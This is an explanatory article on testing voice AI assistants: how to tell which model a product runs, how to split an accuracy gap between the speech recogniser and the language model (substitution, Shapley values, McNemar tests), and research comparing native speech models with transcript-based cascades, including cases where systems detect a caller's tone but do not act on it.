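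Companies can legitimately write similar instructions, for example to make an assistant use the product's name. The name an assistant gives may therefore come from its training, its instructions or a guess, and the user cannot tell which. The core model is even less reliable about the other components. If the software gives the model a transcript as if the user had typed it, nothing in the model's input shows that a speech recogniser was involved.

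### The voice mode's knowledge cutoff

On April 10, 2026, Willison wrote that ChatGPT's voice mode, when asked for its knowledge cutoff (the date at which a model's training data end), gave April 2024. Willison concluded that the voice mode ran on "a GPT-4o era model".

The voice mode's stated training cutoff is weak evidence of which model it used. A model cannot inspect its training data to find the latest date. It may repeat a date from its instructions or guess from the text it learned. Such a guess can easily be too early because people keep writing about events for years. Several models can also share a cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini Audio* gives a cutoff of October 1, 2023 for a related model, which does not match the voice mode's answer. The voice mode may have run on a version trained on later data, or its answer may have been wrong.

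Other evidence makes Willison's inference much stronger. According to TechRadar, written chats could use GPT-5.1 at a time when OpenAI said paid voice sessions began with GPT-4o. *ChatGPT Gets seamless voice mode*, a news report on the same update, dates it to November 26, 2025 and also names GPT-4o. Both reports may rely on the same OpenAI statement, so the second adds little evidence.

The reports were more than four months old when Willison wrote, and one official document seemed to contradict them. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. A tester who relied on this notice would have ruled out GPT-4o in April. But the notice may have applied only to models that users could select for written chats.

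When OpenAI introduced GPT-Live in July, it described the older Advanced Voice Mode as a single model that took in and produced audio. It also reported that GPT-Live did substantially better on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions. Both statements fit an older model used only for voice, but OpenAI did not name it. Willison wrote that month that the cutoff had been "some time in 2024", which is less exact than the date in April. The evidence makes it very likely that the voice mode and the newest written chats used different models, and probable that the voice model belonged to the GPT-4o generation, but it does not establish the exact version.

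Questions about dated events would have tested the cutoff more directly. With web search off, a tester could have asked for:

- the score in the Rugby World Cup final of October 2023 (South Africa 12, New Zealand 11)
- the score in the Super Bowl of February 2024 (Kansas City 25, San Francisco 22)
- the scorer of the winning goal in the men's European football final of July 2024 (Mikel Oyarzabal)

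A model whose data ended on October 1, 2023 could answer these questions only by luck. One with data up to April 2024 might know the answers to the first two. Asking only who won would be a poorer test, since a guess is right about half the time. Asking for the date of a solar eclipse would be useless, because astronomers publish it years ahead.

Correct answers about past events are stronger evidence of when a model's training data ends than wrong answers are. If a model without search correctly gives the outcomes of several events that are hard to guess, its training data must extend past those events. If it fails, the data may end earlier or may include too little about the event. A tester should therefore ask about many events from each period and put the same questions to candidate models through an API, to see where each one's accuracy drops. This shows roughly when a model's knowledge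 ends, but doesn't identify the model. If the product passes questions to a second model, the test may show when that model's knowledge ends instead.

### Wording a conclusion when the parts are undisclosed

When a service scored differently from the official one, Zhang and colleagues reported only that it did not reproduce the official results. They called the evidence consistent with substitution only when a fingerprint matched a specific other model, and even then they did not treat the match as proof or as evidence of the operator's intent. The same caution is appropriate when testing assistants.

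| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Voice mode gives April 2024 as its cutoff; earlier press reports name GPT-4o | "ChatGPT's voice mode in April 2026, probably running a GPT-4o-generation model" | "GPT-4o" |
| Tester requests a named image generator; the record has no model name | "We requested gpt-image-2.5-flare but could not confirm that it ran" | "gpt-image-2.5-flare drew this picture" |
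| Answers differ from the reference and match no known model | "The service did not reproduce the reference on these prompts" | "The company substituted a cheaper model" |
| A test of 250 requests finds no difference | "We detected no difference in 250 requests on this date" | "The service runs the model it names" |

If nobody outside the company knows how the parts fit together, the product should remain the subject of the sentence. In the bus stop example, a tester could write that the app missed the crossed-out time on a given date and the developer has not disclosed whether the core model received the photo or a description of it. If the core model received the photo, it may have failed to see or use the red line. If it received a description that left out the line, the image reader is responsible.

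## Measuring how much each part contributed

To measure how much one part of the product affected the result, and not just whether it ran, a tester changes that part, keeps everything else the same and asks the same questions again. Any change in the score beyond ordinary random variation is due to that part.

This example uses invented numbers. A company's written chat runs on its core model, while its voice product sends a speech recogniser's transcripts to a faster but weaker language model. A tester inside the company, who can run each part separately, records 200 multiple-choice questions. Each recording contains only the question, and the model receives the four answer options as text. The tester gives both language models every question twice, once as correct text and once as the recogniser's transcript, and counts the correct answers.

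| | Correct text | Recogniser's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Core model | 180 | 164 |
| Voice product's weaker model | 140 | 130 |

The voice product gets 130 questions right, 50 fewer than the core model gets from correct text. Both the transcripts and the weaker model contribute to this gap.

### Four comparisons

Replacing the transcripts with gold transcripts, which a person has checked against the recordings, raises the core model's score from 164 to 180, so transcription errors lowered its score by 16 questions. A photo has no single correct text to substitute, and a description of the bus timetable that lists the 22:40 as cancelled already contains much of the reasoning.

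Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used this kind of substitution on a system that wrote captions for photos. One component listed words for the objects and activities in a photo, a language model turned the list into 500 possible captions, and a third component picked the best one. Paid online workers corrected the output of one component, the system continued from there, and workers rated the final caption. Without corrections, 57.8% of the captions for 1,000 photos were satisfactory. Correcting the word list raised this to 68.0%, removing bad captions from the language model's output raised it to 59.3%, and correcting the final choice raised it to 73.6%. All the corrections combined raised it to 86.9%. The system's designers had assumed that improving the word list would help more than improving the final choice.

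To compare two core models, the tester gives both the same saved transcripts, errors included. In the example, the core model gets 164 right and the weaker model gets 130, a difference of 34. Matched-backbone testing applies the same principle to speech models by comparing systems built on the same language model.

A component that helps one core model may hurt another. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) added a self-checking step to systems that could already call tools, and scored their answers from 0 to 1 by how well the words matched the correct answer. The step lowered the score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 0.284 to 0.212, but raised that of a 70-billion-parameter version from 0.369 to 0.441. Each figure comes from a single run of 100 questions. Ten repeated runs confirmed that the step hurt the 8-billion-parameter model, though by less than in the single run.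 Liu did not repeat the test on the larger model.

Testers can also keep the core model and change the component. Suppose the core model answers 172 questions correctly using transcripts from a second recogniser. Switching recognisers would then recover half of the 16 lost questions, and recovering the rest would require a recogniser better than either.

Withholding the input shows how much the model can do without it, as Requena and colleagues did with exam pictures. Given only the answer options, the core model might get 60 of the 200 questions right, compared with an average of 50 from guessing. Receiving the question as correct text therefore adds 120 correct answers, and receiving it as a transcript adds 104.

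### When a correction changes nothing

If correcting a part's output raises the score, that part's errors were lowering it. If the score stays the same, the part may still be faulty, because a later part can hide the improvement. For example, if the voice product's software passes on only the first ten words of each transcript, correcting the full transcripts might not raise the score, even if they contain many errors.

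Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, found that a later part of a system can hide the benefit of correcting an earlier one. The study used a simulated investment system that contains no language model. One part estimated whether the market was rising, stagnant or in crisis, a second used the estimate to generate possible future returns, and a third chose the investments. Replacing the estimate with the true market state did not detectably improve the results. The second part reproduced only 29% of the true difference in average returns between rising markets and crises, so most of the information was lost there. When Alzahrani bypassed that part and used clean data from the simulated past, the system's ratio of return to risk rose from 0.47 to 1.14. Alzahrani therefore records a correction that has no effect as "unresolved" whenever a later part could have hidden its benefit.

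A correction can make the result worse. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses in Nushi and colleagues' study, the word list wrongly included "computer". The language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, and after workers corrected the list, it produced a caption about a person.

The choice of questions also limits what a substitution can reveal. If none of the 200 questions contained a name or a number, a recogniser that often gets names wrong might appear to do no harm. In Alzahrani's investment simulation, perfect knowledge of the market improved the return-to-risk ratio by just 0.07, give or take 0.08, when the system could only switch between two fixed portfolios. The same knowledge improved the ratio by 0.28 when the system could choose a different mix of investments for each state of the market.

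### Why the recogniser has no single share of the gap

In the example, the cost of each part depends on which one the tester changes first.

| Order of changes | Cost of transcription | Cost of the weaker model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts first, then the weaker model | 180 − 164 = 16 | 164 − 130 = 34 | 50 |
| Weaker model first, then transcripts | 140 − 130 = 10 | 180 − 140 = 40 | 50 |

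The weaker model loses fewer correct answers to transcription, probably because it would have got some of the badly transcribed questions wrong anyway. The difference, 16 − 10 = 6, is the interaction. It is the same for the other part, since 40 − 34 is also 6. Adding the loss from transcription alone to the loss from the weaker model alone gives 16 + 40 = 56, which counts those six questions twice.

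The recogniser accounts for 32% of the gap in one order and 20% in the other. Both calculations are correct, and which one is useful depends on the decision. A company that wants to repair the voice product starts from 130 correct answers. Perfect transcripts would add 10, the stronger model would add 34, and both together would add 50. A developer who plans to use the core model with this recogniser needs the other figure, a loss of 16 correct answers.

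If the tester needs one number per part, they can average the results from the two orders. Transcription then accounts for (16 + 10) / 2 = 13 lost questions and the weaker model for (40 + 34) / 2 = 37. These averages are called Shapley values. Shapley devised them in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. His later paper, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Shorrocks adapted the method in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (2013) to divide a quantity such as income inequality among its causes.

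For n parts, the Shapley value of part i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other parts, including the empty set. |S| is the number of parts in the set, and v(S) is the number of questions lost when the tester changes only those parts. With two parts, both terms have a weight of ½. With three, the weights are ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓.

Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* that this is the only division with four properties. The contributions add up to the total, they do not depend on the order, and a part that never changes the result gets zero. They are also linear, so if a tester adds the scores from two tests, the contributions add up as well. With two parts, the method splits the interaction equally, which gives 10 + 3 for transcription and 34 + 3 for the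 weaker model. The equal split is a convention, and nothing in the scores shows that three of the six questions belong to the recogniser. A tester who reports the averages should therefore also report the four scores.

Researchers have recently applied the method to agents, systems in which language models plan and carry out tasks in several steps. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. A small language model ran all four by default, and the researchers substituted the model under test for it in each of the 16 possible combinations of modules. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language model. Each additional part doubles the number of combinations, so testers of a large product may have to group some parts.

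Liu's results also show how percentages can mislead. On questions that require several facts, the ability to call tools had a Shapley value of +0.177, while instructions to plan had −0.029, so they lowered the score on average. Liu gives tools 70% of the total, counting negative effects as if they were positive. Tools would account for about 108% of the net improvement. The values changed with the task too. Self-checking contributed 0.004 on these questions and 0.065 on school mathematics.

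### Blame for a single wrong answer

Shapley values describe each part's contribution across a whole set of questions, but a developer may need to know why one answer was wrong. Researchers studying systems of several language models usually look for the one agent and one step responsible for a failure, a format described in the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026). *DCFA* (2026) defines the target as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a failed run may contain several steps whose correction could reverse the failure, and that the benchmark's rules select the earliest.

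In a cascade, this rule tends to attribute errors to the recogniser. Suppose the recogniser drops the question mark at the bus stop, and either a correct transcript or a stronger language model would have led to the right answer. The rule attributes the error to the recogniser because the recogniser ran first.

A developer with a log of the failed run can ask another language model where the mistake occurred. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested three ways of doing this: showing the model the whole log, showing it one step at a time, or having it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contains the mistake. The result is only that model's judgement, and *DCFA* criticises such methods as often shallow and less accurate on long logs. Rerunning the question with one part corrected tests the cause directly. The developer should run both the original and corrected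 versions several times, since the answer might have changed without the correction.

### Testing whether a difference is due to chance

The core model's loss of 16 questions could still be due to luck. To check, the tester needs the model's result on each question with each of the two inputs.

| | Right from transcript | Wrong from transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Right from correct text | 160 | 20 |
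| Wrong from correct text | 4 | 16 |

McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave a test for two percentages that come from the same people or items. It uses only the 24 questions on which the results differ. If the input made no difference, about half of them should favour each side. The statistic is:

(20 − 4)² / (20 + 4) = 256 / 24 = 10.7

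Comparing this with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.001, which is strong evidence that the transcripts made a difference.

If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of 200 questions, the p-value would be about 0.02. That calculation allows for one set being harder than the other, which is impossible here because both sets are the same. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical comparison of a language model with a compressed copy. In this example, the factor is about 1.4.

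Testers cannot run the test from the totals alone. Scores of 180 and 164 could also arise if 36 questions were answered correctly only from the correct text and 20 only from the transcripts, and the p-value would then be about 0.03. Testers should therefore publish the result for each question.

The version of the test also matters when few results differ. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a medical study of 21 children in which seven changed in one direction and one in the other. The plain test gives a p-value of 0.034 and the exact version gives 0.070. They recommend the mid-p version, which gives 0.039. In 9,595 scenarios, the mid-p version never exceeded its 5% false-alarm limit, and it detected real differences almost as often as the plain test. In the 200-question example the mid-p value is 0.0009, so the choice makes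 no practical difference.

McNemar's test also requires the errors to be independent. Gillick and Cox (1989), in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, found it most appropriate for recognisers of isolated words and proposed a different paired test for connected speech. For an assistant, the tester can score whole questions instead of words. Questions about the same recording still belong in one group, because one bad passage may affect them all.

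The interaction is much harder to establish than the 16-question loss. Suppose the weaker model has a net loss of 10 because it gets 17 questions right only from correct text and seven only from transcripts. If those questions are unrelated to the ones on which the core model's results differ, the interaction has a standard error of about seven questions. An estimate of six could then easily be chance, and the tester would need at least 1,000 similar questions to establish it. Alzahrani had the same difficulty. One interaction appeared to account for 55% of an improvement, but the margin of error from six runs included zero.

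The four scores allow six pairwise comparisons, and testing all six raises the risk of a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) calculates that six tests at the usual 5% level have up to about a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testers can choose the comparisons they need before seeing the results, or divide the 5% by six and require a p-value below about 0.008. The transcription loss meets this stricter threshold.

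### What spoils a comparison

Even a very small p-value shows only that the two runs differed. The cause may be something other than the part the tester meant to change:

- A product may give its model hidden instructions, for example to keep answers short or to ask a question first. The tester should use the same instructions in every run, word for word.
- Web search or a calculator may have been available in only one of the runs. The tester should allow the same tools in both or switch them all off.
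- Spoken answers are usually shorter than written ones, and a grader who rewards every correct detail will favour the longer answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, though they may also change how well the model does.
- A developer may have set the voice product to reason less so that it responds quickly. If the comparison is between two models, both need comparable settings.
- The provider may replace a model or component halfway through the test. Alternating between the two conditions, question by question, prevents the change from affecting only one of them.

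Results can vary randomly even when everything else is equal. Kübler and colleagues explain that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove chance from its choice of words, because small rounding errors differ with the hardware, the software and the other requests processed at the same time. They cite work in which such differences changed the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%. In Liu's study, the configuration with tools alone scored 0.284 in the first run and averaged 0.233 over ten runs.

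*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this run-to-run variation from variation due to the choice of test questions. A tester can measure run-to-run variation by repeating the same questions, but repetition does not reduce the variation due to question choice. In the example, the tester could run the core model twice on the correct text. If eight answers changed between right and wrong, some of the 24 differences between text and transcripts would probably also be due to run-to-run variation.

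One remedy is to run each question several times. *DRBENCHER* (2026) used a majority vote over three runs to decide whether a model had answered each of 268 questions correctly, and then applied McNemar's test. Users normally ask only once, so a majority vote hides some of the unreliability they experience. The average over single answers is therefore the better figure for a claim about a product.

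### When the parts cannot be swapped

A tester outside the company might have only two of the four scores, 180 from the core model through an API and 130 from the voice app, which show a gap of 50 but not its causes. The tester could run the recordings through a public recogniser and give those transcripts to the core model. If it got 164 right, transcription would appear to account for 16 of the lost questions and the rest of the product for 34. However, this tests only one of the two orders in which the parts can be swapped, and the app may use a different recogniser. Without the weaker model's score on correct text, the tester cannot calculate the interaction or the Shapley values.

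In any voice app, a tester can play ordinary recordings and then studio-quality recordings of the same questions. If the score rises from 130 to 137, poor sound had lowered the score by about seven questions. Transcription errors as a whole may lower it further, since a recogniser can also get clear speech wrong. Typing the questions into the app would supply correct text, but the app may send typed questions to another model, as ChatGPT very probably did in April 2026.

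Withholding a photo also works in a closed app, as does comparing results before and after an update. If a company announces that it has replaced the recogniser, a tester who kept the recordings and the answers to each question can repeat the test and compare each new answer with the old one. This is weaker evidence than a controlled substitution because the company may have changed other parts in the same release. Repeating the test a few times before the update would at least show how much the score varies when the company has announced no change.

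## Telling transcription errors from reasoning errors in speech

Suppose the person at the bus stop asks aloud, "Does the ten-forty run on Saturdays?", and the assistant replies about a 10:14 bus. The recogniser may have written "ten-fourteen", or the core model may have received the right words and confused two buses. Replacing the transcripts with correct ones for a whole set of questions shows how many more the assistant would answer correctly without the recogniser's errors, but it does not explain this mistake. Testers also cannot use this method on a native speech model, because it has no transcript to replace.

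### Keeping the recording, the transcript and the answer

In a cascade, a tester can usually locate a single error by saving the recording, the transcript the core model received, and the answer. The tester then listens to the recording, writes a gold transcript, and gives it to the core model several times with the same instructions and tools.

| Does the saved transcript match the recording? | Answers from the gold transcript | Likely source of the error |
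|---|---|---|
| No | Right | Recogniser |
| No | Wrong | Core model; the recogniser's mistake may not have mattered |
| Yes | Wrong | Core model, or information that the words do not carry |
| Yes | Right | Random variation between runs |

Errors matter in the first column if they change the meaning. A missing "um" is usually harmless, but one wrong digit can send someone to the wrong bus. The third row needs a further check of whether a careful person could answer correctly from the transcript alone. If so, the core model reasoned badly. If the person would have to hear the recording, perhaps to notice that the speaker is joking, then converting the speech to text removed information the core model needed.

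Across many recordings, the same records can be used to measure how much each stage lowers accuracy. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, tested systems that turn spoken commands into instructions for software. One was a cascade that passed Whisper's transcripts to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which they had trained further on written examples of the task. On requests to a home assistant, the cascade identified what the user wanted in 91.2% of cases from correct transcripts and 82.0% from recordings without added noise. The language model therefore failed on 8.8% of requests even with correct transcripts, and transcription errors lowered accuracy by another 9.2 points. On a simpler set of smart-home commands, the language model made no errors from correct transcripts, so every failure on the recordings began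 with a transcription error.

Whether the same reasoning applies to a native speech model, which leaves no such record, depends on how closely it behaves like a cascade.

### Acoustic surplus

Billa's *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* addresses this question, starting from a definition of what a transcript leaves out. The definition uses mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a recording A, its transcript T and the correct answer Y:

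acoustic surplus = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

The surplus is the amount of information about the answer in the recording minus the amount in the transcript. It measures what a system loses by reading the transcript instead of hearing the recording. It cannot be negative, because the recogniser makes the transcript from the recording alone and so cannot add information about the answer.

If half the people who say "the ten-forty is still running" are asking and half are stating a fact, and only their intonation shows which, then a recording provides one bit of information for telling the questions from the statements. An unpunctuated transcript provides none, so the surplus is one bit. For identifying the bus, the recording and the transcript provide the same information, so the surplus is zero.

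Billa calls a task text-sufficient when the surplus is close to zero, as it is for answering factual questions or sorting news stories by topic. Recognising emotion or sarcasm is text-insufficient. The label depends on the speech recogniser as well as the task, because a transcript that reads "ten-fourteen" is no longer enough to identify the bus.

The hypothesis is that a speech model and a cascade with the same backbone will give the same answers on text-sufficient tasks, including the same wrong ones. This needs testing because it does not follow from the definition of text-sufficient alone. A surplus of zero means that a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from hearing the recording, but two imperfect models can still use the same information differently.

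### Comparing systems with the same backbone

Qwen2-Audio is a speech model with Qwen2-7B as its backbone. If a tester compared it with a cascade of Whisper and the newer Qwen2.5-7B, the two might disagree because Qwen2-Audio takes in sound directly or because the cascade has a better language model. Matched-backbone testing removes the second explanation by giving Whisper's transcripts to the same language model that the speech model uses. The match is imperfect if the developers changed the backbone while training it on speech.

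Billa tested the speech models Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each of the first three had its own matched cascade. Two more cascades used Qwen2.5-7B, a strong one with a large version of Whisper and a weak one with a small version. Gemini's backbone is not public, so Billa could compare Gemini only with cascades that had a different backbone.

Four of the six tasks were text-sufficient: trivia, news topics (AG News), the sentiment of short reviews (SST-2) and multiple-choice commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA). Synthetic voices read these aloud. The other two used television clips to test recognition of emotions in dialogue from *Friends* (MELD) and of sarcasm (MUStARD). To test whether two systems work alike, Billa compared their answers one by one, since systems with similar scores can fail on different questions.

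The main measure is Cohen's kappa, or κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two systems each label 50 of 100 reviews positive and 50 negative, and they agree on 80. Random labels in those proportions would agree on about 50, so κ is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

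Shared correct answers also raise κ. If two systems each got 85% of four-way questions right and their errors were unrelated, κ would be about 0.64. Conditional error overlap therefore uses only the questions both systems got wrong, and is the share of these on which they chose the same wrong answer. If both failed on 20 news stories and chose the same wrong topic for 18, the overlap would be 0.90. If they chose at random among the three wrong topics, they would match about a third of the time.

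Ultravox came closest to its matched cascade, with a κ of 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on sentiment. On the commonsense questions, McNemar's test found no significant difference in accuracy between the two (p = 0.29). The choice of backbone greatly affected some of these figures.

| Speech model and task | κ with the strong cascade (different backbone) | κ with the matched cascade |
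|---|---|---|
| Ultravox, commonsense questions | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Ultravox, emotion | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Ultravox, sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-Audio, sentiment | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2-Audio, emotion | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2-Audio, sarcasm | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A tester who compared Ultravox with only the strong cascade would have blamed Ultravox's handling of sound for disagreements that came from its language model. Matching the language models raised κ from 0.65 to 0.78 but did not remove all the disagreements. The strong and weak cascades, which differ only in the recogniser, had a κ of 0.96 on commonsense questions, so matching closed less than half the gap to that level.

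Qwen2-Audio behaved differently from a cascade, even a matched one. Their agreement on sarcasm was very low (κ = 0.05), possibly because Qwen2-Audio was using the speakers' voices, but it answered the yes-or-no question correctly only 52.8% of the time, so the difference brought little benefit. Phi-4-Multimodal agreed well with its cascade on news topics (κ = 0.85) but poorly on emotion (κ = 0.23), where it was also the least accurate of the four speech models.

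The error overlap between Ultravox and its matched cascade was 0.96 on news topics and 0.85 on commonsense questions. The transcript was correct for 81% of the news stories that both systems got wrong, so better transcription would not have helped the cascade on those stories. Billa attributes these errors to the language model. In one example, both systems filed a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft under business instead of science and technology. Many people would do the same, so some shared errors may reflect debatable labels. Other shared errors began with the audio. Whisper wrote "Amante" for "mountie", and both systems then chose New York City over Toronto. On sentiment, 66% of shared errors involved a faulty transcript, since losing one "not" can reverse a review's meaning.

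Comparing error overlap with chance is a weak test, because all models tend to give some of the same wrong answers. A stronger test compares matched pairs with pairs that have different backbones, and the matched pairs consistently had higher overlap.

### Looking for a transcript inside the model

Two systems can give the same answers in different ways. Billa examined Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio with two techniques to see whether speech models form something like a transcript internally.

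The first, the logit lens, takes the step that normally converts a language model's last layer of output into words and applies it to earlier layers too. This shows which words the model's internal numbers are closest to at each stage of processing. In Ultravox, recognisable words emerged in the later layers, and by the last layer 34% of the words read out this way appeared in the true transcript. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens gave "the House of Commons in July". Qwen2-Audio reached only 23%, and its output was in fragments of several languages.

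Billa then gave the text that the logit lens recovered from Ultravox to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B, Ultravox's backbone, as if it were a transcript. On news topics, the copy was right 88.1% of the time, compared with 86.7% for Ultravox. On sentiment it scored 51.3%, close to chance, while Ultravox scored 84.2%. On commonsense questions it scored 33.1% and Ultravox 66.9%. A few recovered keywords are enough to identify a news topic, but for the other tasks Ultravox must have used information that the logit lens did not recover.

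The second technique, concept erasure, removes the parts of the model's internal numbers that a linear formula could use to predict something, in this case the first word of the recording. Afterward, both models scored between 0.0% and 0.3% on every task. Removing an equally large random part lowered Ultravox's score by only 4 points on news topics, but by 12 on commonsense questions. Billa concludes that the models need their internal text to answer.

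The near-zero scores suggest that the model no longer produced usable answers, since a model that had merely lost the content of a review would still guess its sentiment correctly about half the time. Billa applied the erasure at every step, including while the model was writing, so it probably damaged the model's ability to write as well as its understanding of the recording. Milder erasures had smaller effects. When Billa removed the information that predicts individual characters, Ultravox still scored 63.8% on sentiment.

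The evidence that the models do not use acoustic information is also limited. Pitch and loudness remained readable in the last layer of both models, and erasing them lowered Ultravox's scores by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm. Qwen2-Audio's emotion score fell by 18.0 points, but random erasure lowered it by about 24. Linear methods would also miss information that a model stores in a more complex form.

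The behavioural result is more useful for attribution. If a matched cascade makes the same mistake from a correct transcript, the language model probably caused it, whether or not the speech model has an internal transcript. But this result is strong only for Ultravox, on clean recordings of text-sufficient tasks. The three models with public weights are small, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations older than Gemini 3.8 Live.

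### Noise and newer models

On clean recordings, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the strong cascade on sentiment by 2.0 points. Billa then added the babble of several voices at 0 dB, which is as loud as the speech. Gemini's score fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, while the cascade lost 2.6 points and finished 5.6 ahead. Billa credits Whisper, which is robust to noise because it was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio.

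Choi and colleagues found nearly the opposite with a newer speech model, Qwen2.5-Omni. With babble at 0 dB, the 7-billion-parameter version produced the correct function call for 55.3% of smart-home commands, compared with 44.8% for a cascade of similar size. It also identified the intent of 33.3% of home-assistant requests, compared with 26.1% for the cascade. Both studies used the same version of Whisper and took their babble from the same collection.

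Noise lowered the strong cascade's score by at most 4.2 points in Billa's tests, but the drop was more than 55 points in Choi and colleagues' test of home-assistant requests. The newer speech model may explain part of the difference, but the material probably matters more. A news story contains many clues to its topic, whereas a short command can depend on a single word. For example, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade tried to deactivate the feet. Qwen2.5-Omni understood the command.

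Qwen2.5-Omni's errors tended to be in the details. When asked for rap music, the 3-billion-parameter version correctly chose to play music but selected rock, although Whisper had transcribed the request perfectly. The advantage over the cascades was less consistent on names, dates and other details. Choi and colleagues tested one model family and trained each model once. Two of them, Jung and Choi, also compared the 7-billion-parameter model with a cascade in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026). Direct audio again did better at every noise level, which extends the finding to Korean but not to another model.

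A larger gap appears when speakers correct themselves, as in "book it for Tuesday, no, Wednesday". *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) compared OpenAI's voice model GPT-Realtime with a cascade that, according to the paper, uses the same underlying language model. On requests with self-corrections, the cascade scored 0.176 and GPT-Realtime 0.588. Even if the transcript keeps the words of a correction, the language model may not be at fault, because Whisper tends to tidy up speech. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026), Whisper's transcripts kept none of the added fillers or repetitions in 150 calls where the important cue was who was speaking or how they spoke. If the recogniser removes the hesitation that marks a correction, the language model may not be able to tell which day the caller wants. A tester needs the saved transcript to check whether this happened.

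### Detecting tone and acting on it

When tone matters, a model can err because it did not detect the tone or because it did not use what it detected. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a test of how much models rely on words alone. Its 7,939 multiple-choice questions ask which emotion a speaker is expressing. In some clips the words are neutral and only the voice carries emotion, as when an actor says "It's eleven o'clock" angrily. In others, the words and voice match or conflict, or there are no words, only sounds such as laughs and sighs.

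When the words were neutral, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the emotion from the audio in 34.9% of clips, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When it also received the transcript, its score rose to 41.7%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score fell from 34.0% to 19.8% with the transcript, apparently because the neutral words led it to answer "neutral". For clips without words, the best score was 22.7%, below the 32.6% that a system would have scored by always giving the most common answer. These models got some information from voices, but much less than from words. The models only had to label the emotion, so the test does not show whether they would act on it.

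In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested detection and action separately in four newer commercial systems: GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni. In one scenario, the system plays an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who is crying but insists that nothing is wrong. Each system ended the call in all five runs. The systems also enrolled a sarcastic volunteer every time and, in 19 of 20 runs, approved a bank transfer that the caller authorised in a frightened voice.

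Yet when the researchers played the opening clips and asked directly, three of the four systems reliably recognised the distress, fear or sarcasm, so their failure came after detection. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, said the caller was frightened in all 20 trials, whether the caller was calm or frightened. A tester who had played only the frightened clip would have thought the system could detect fear.

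Telling the systems to pay attention to the voice, and not to act on the words alone if the two conflicted, helped in the bank transfer scenario, where Gemini then referred the frightened caller to staff in all five runs. In the dispatcher scenario, the same instruction kept the line open in only one of 20 runs. There were few scenarios and the voices were synthetic, although all five human listeners heard the intended emotion.

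Mangla's test, VoxParity, is much larger, with 183 scenarios and 28 systems. In each scenario, the words stay the same but the voice or background changes, which changes the correct action. For example, if a customer agrees to a disconnection while a medical monitor beeps in the background, the utility company should put the disconnection on hold. All four leading systems identified the monitor when asked, but none applied the hold.

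To decide whether a system uses sound at all, Mangla compares it with a cascade that works only from the words:

(system's score from audio − its score from text) − (cascade's score from audio − its score from text)

If a system scores 0.50 from audio and 0.36 from text, it gains 0.14 from audio. If the cascade scores 0.34 and 0.33, it gains 0.01. Subtracting the cascade's gain from the system's removes the effect of misheard words and leaves a difference of 0.13. Of the 23 systems that could also take the test as text, 11 had a difference reliably above zero. By September 2026, some speech models clearly did more than an ordinary cascade, while others showed no measurable advantage.

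For the four leading systems, Mangla estimates that perfect detection would raise the average score by 0.04 and perfect decisions by 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the poor decisions arose because the instructions did not include the relevant rule. On emotional calls, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.40 without the rule, and 0.83 with the rule and a written description of the caller's voice. The estimates for detection are less certain, because an automatic judge approved most of the synthetic clips and agreed with people on only a third of the 61 clips that both rated.

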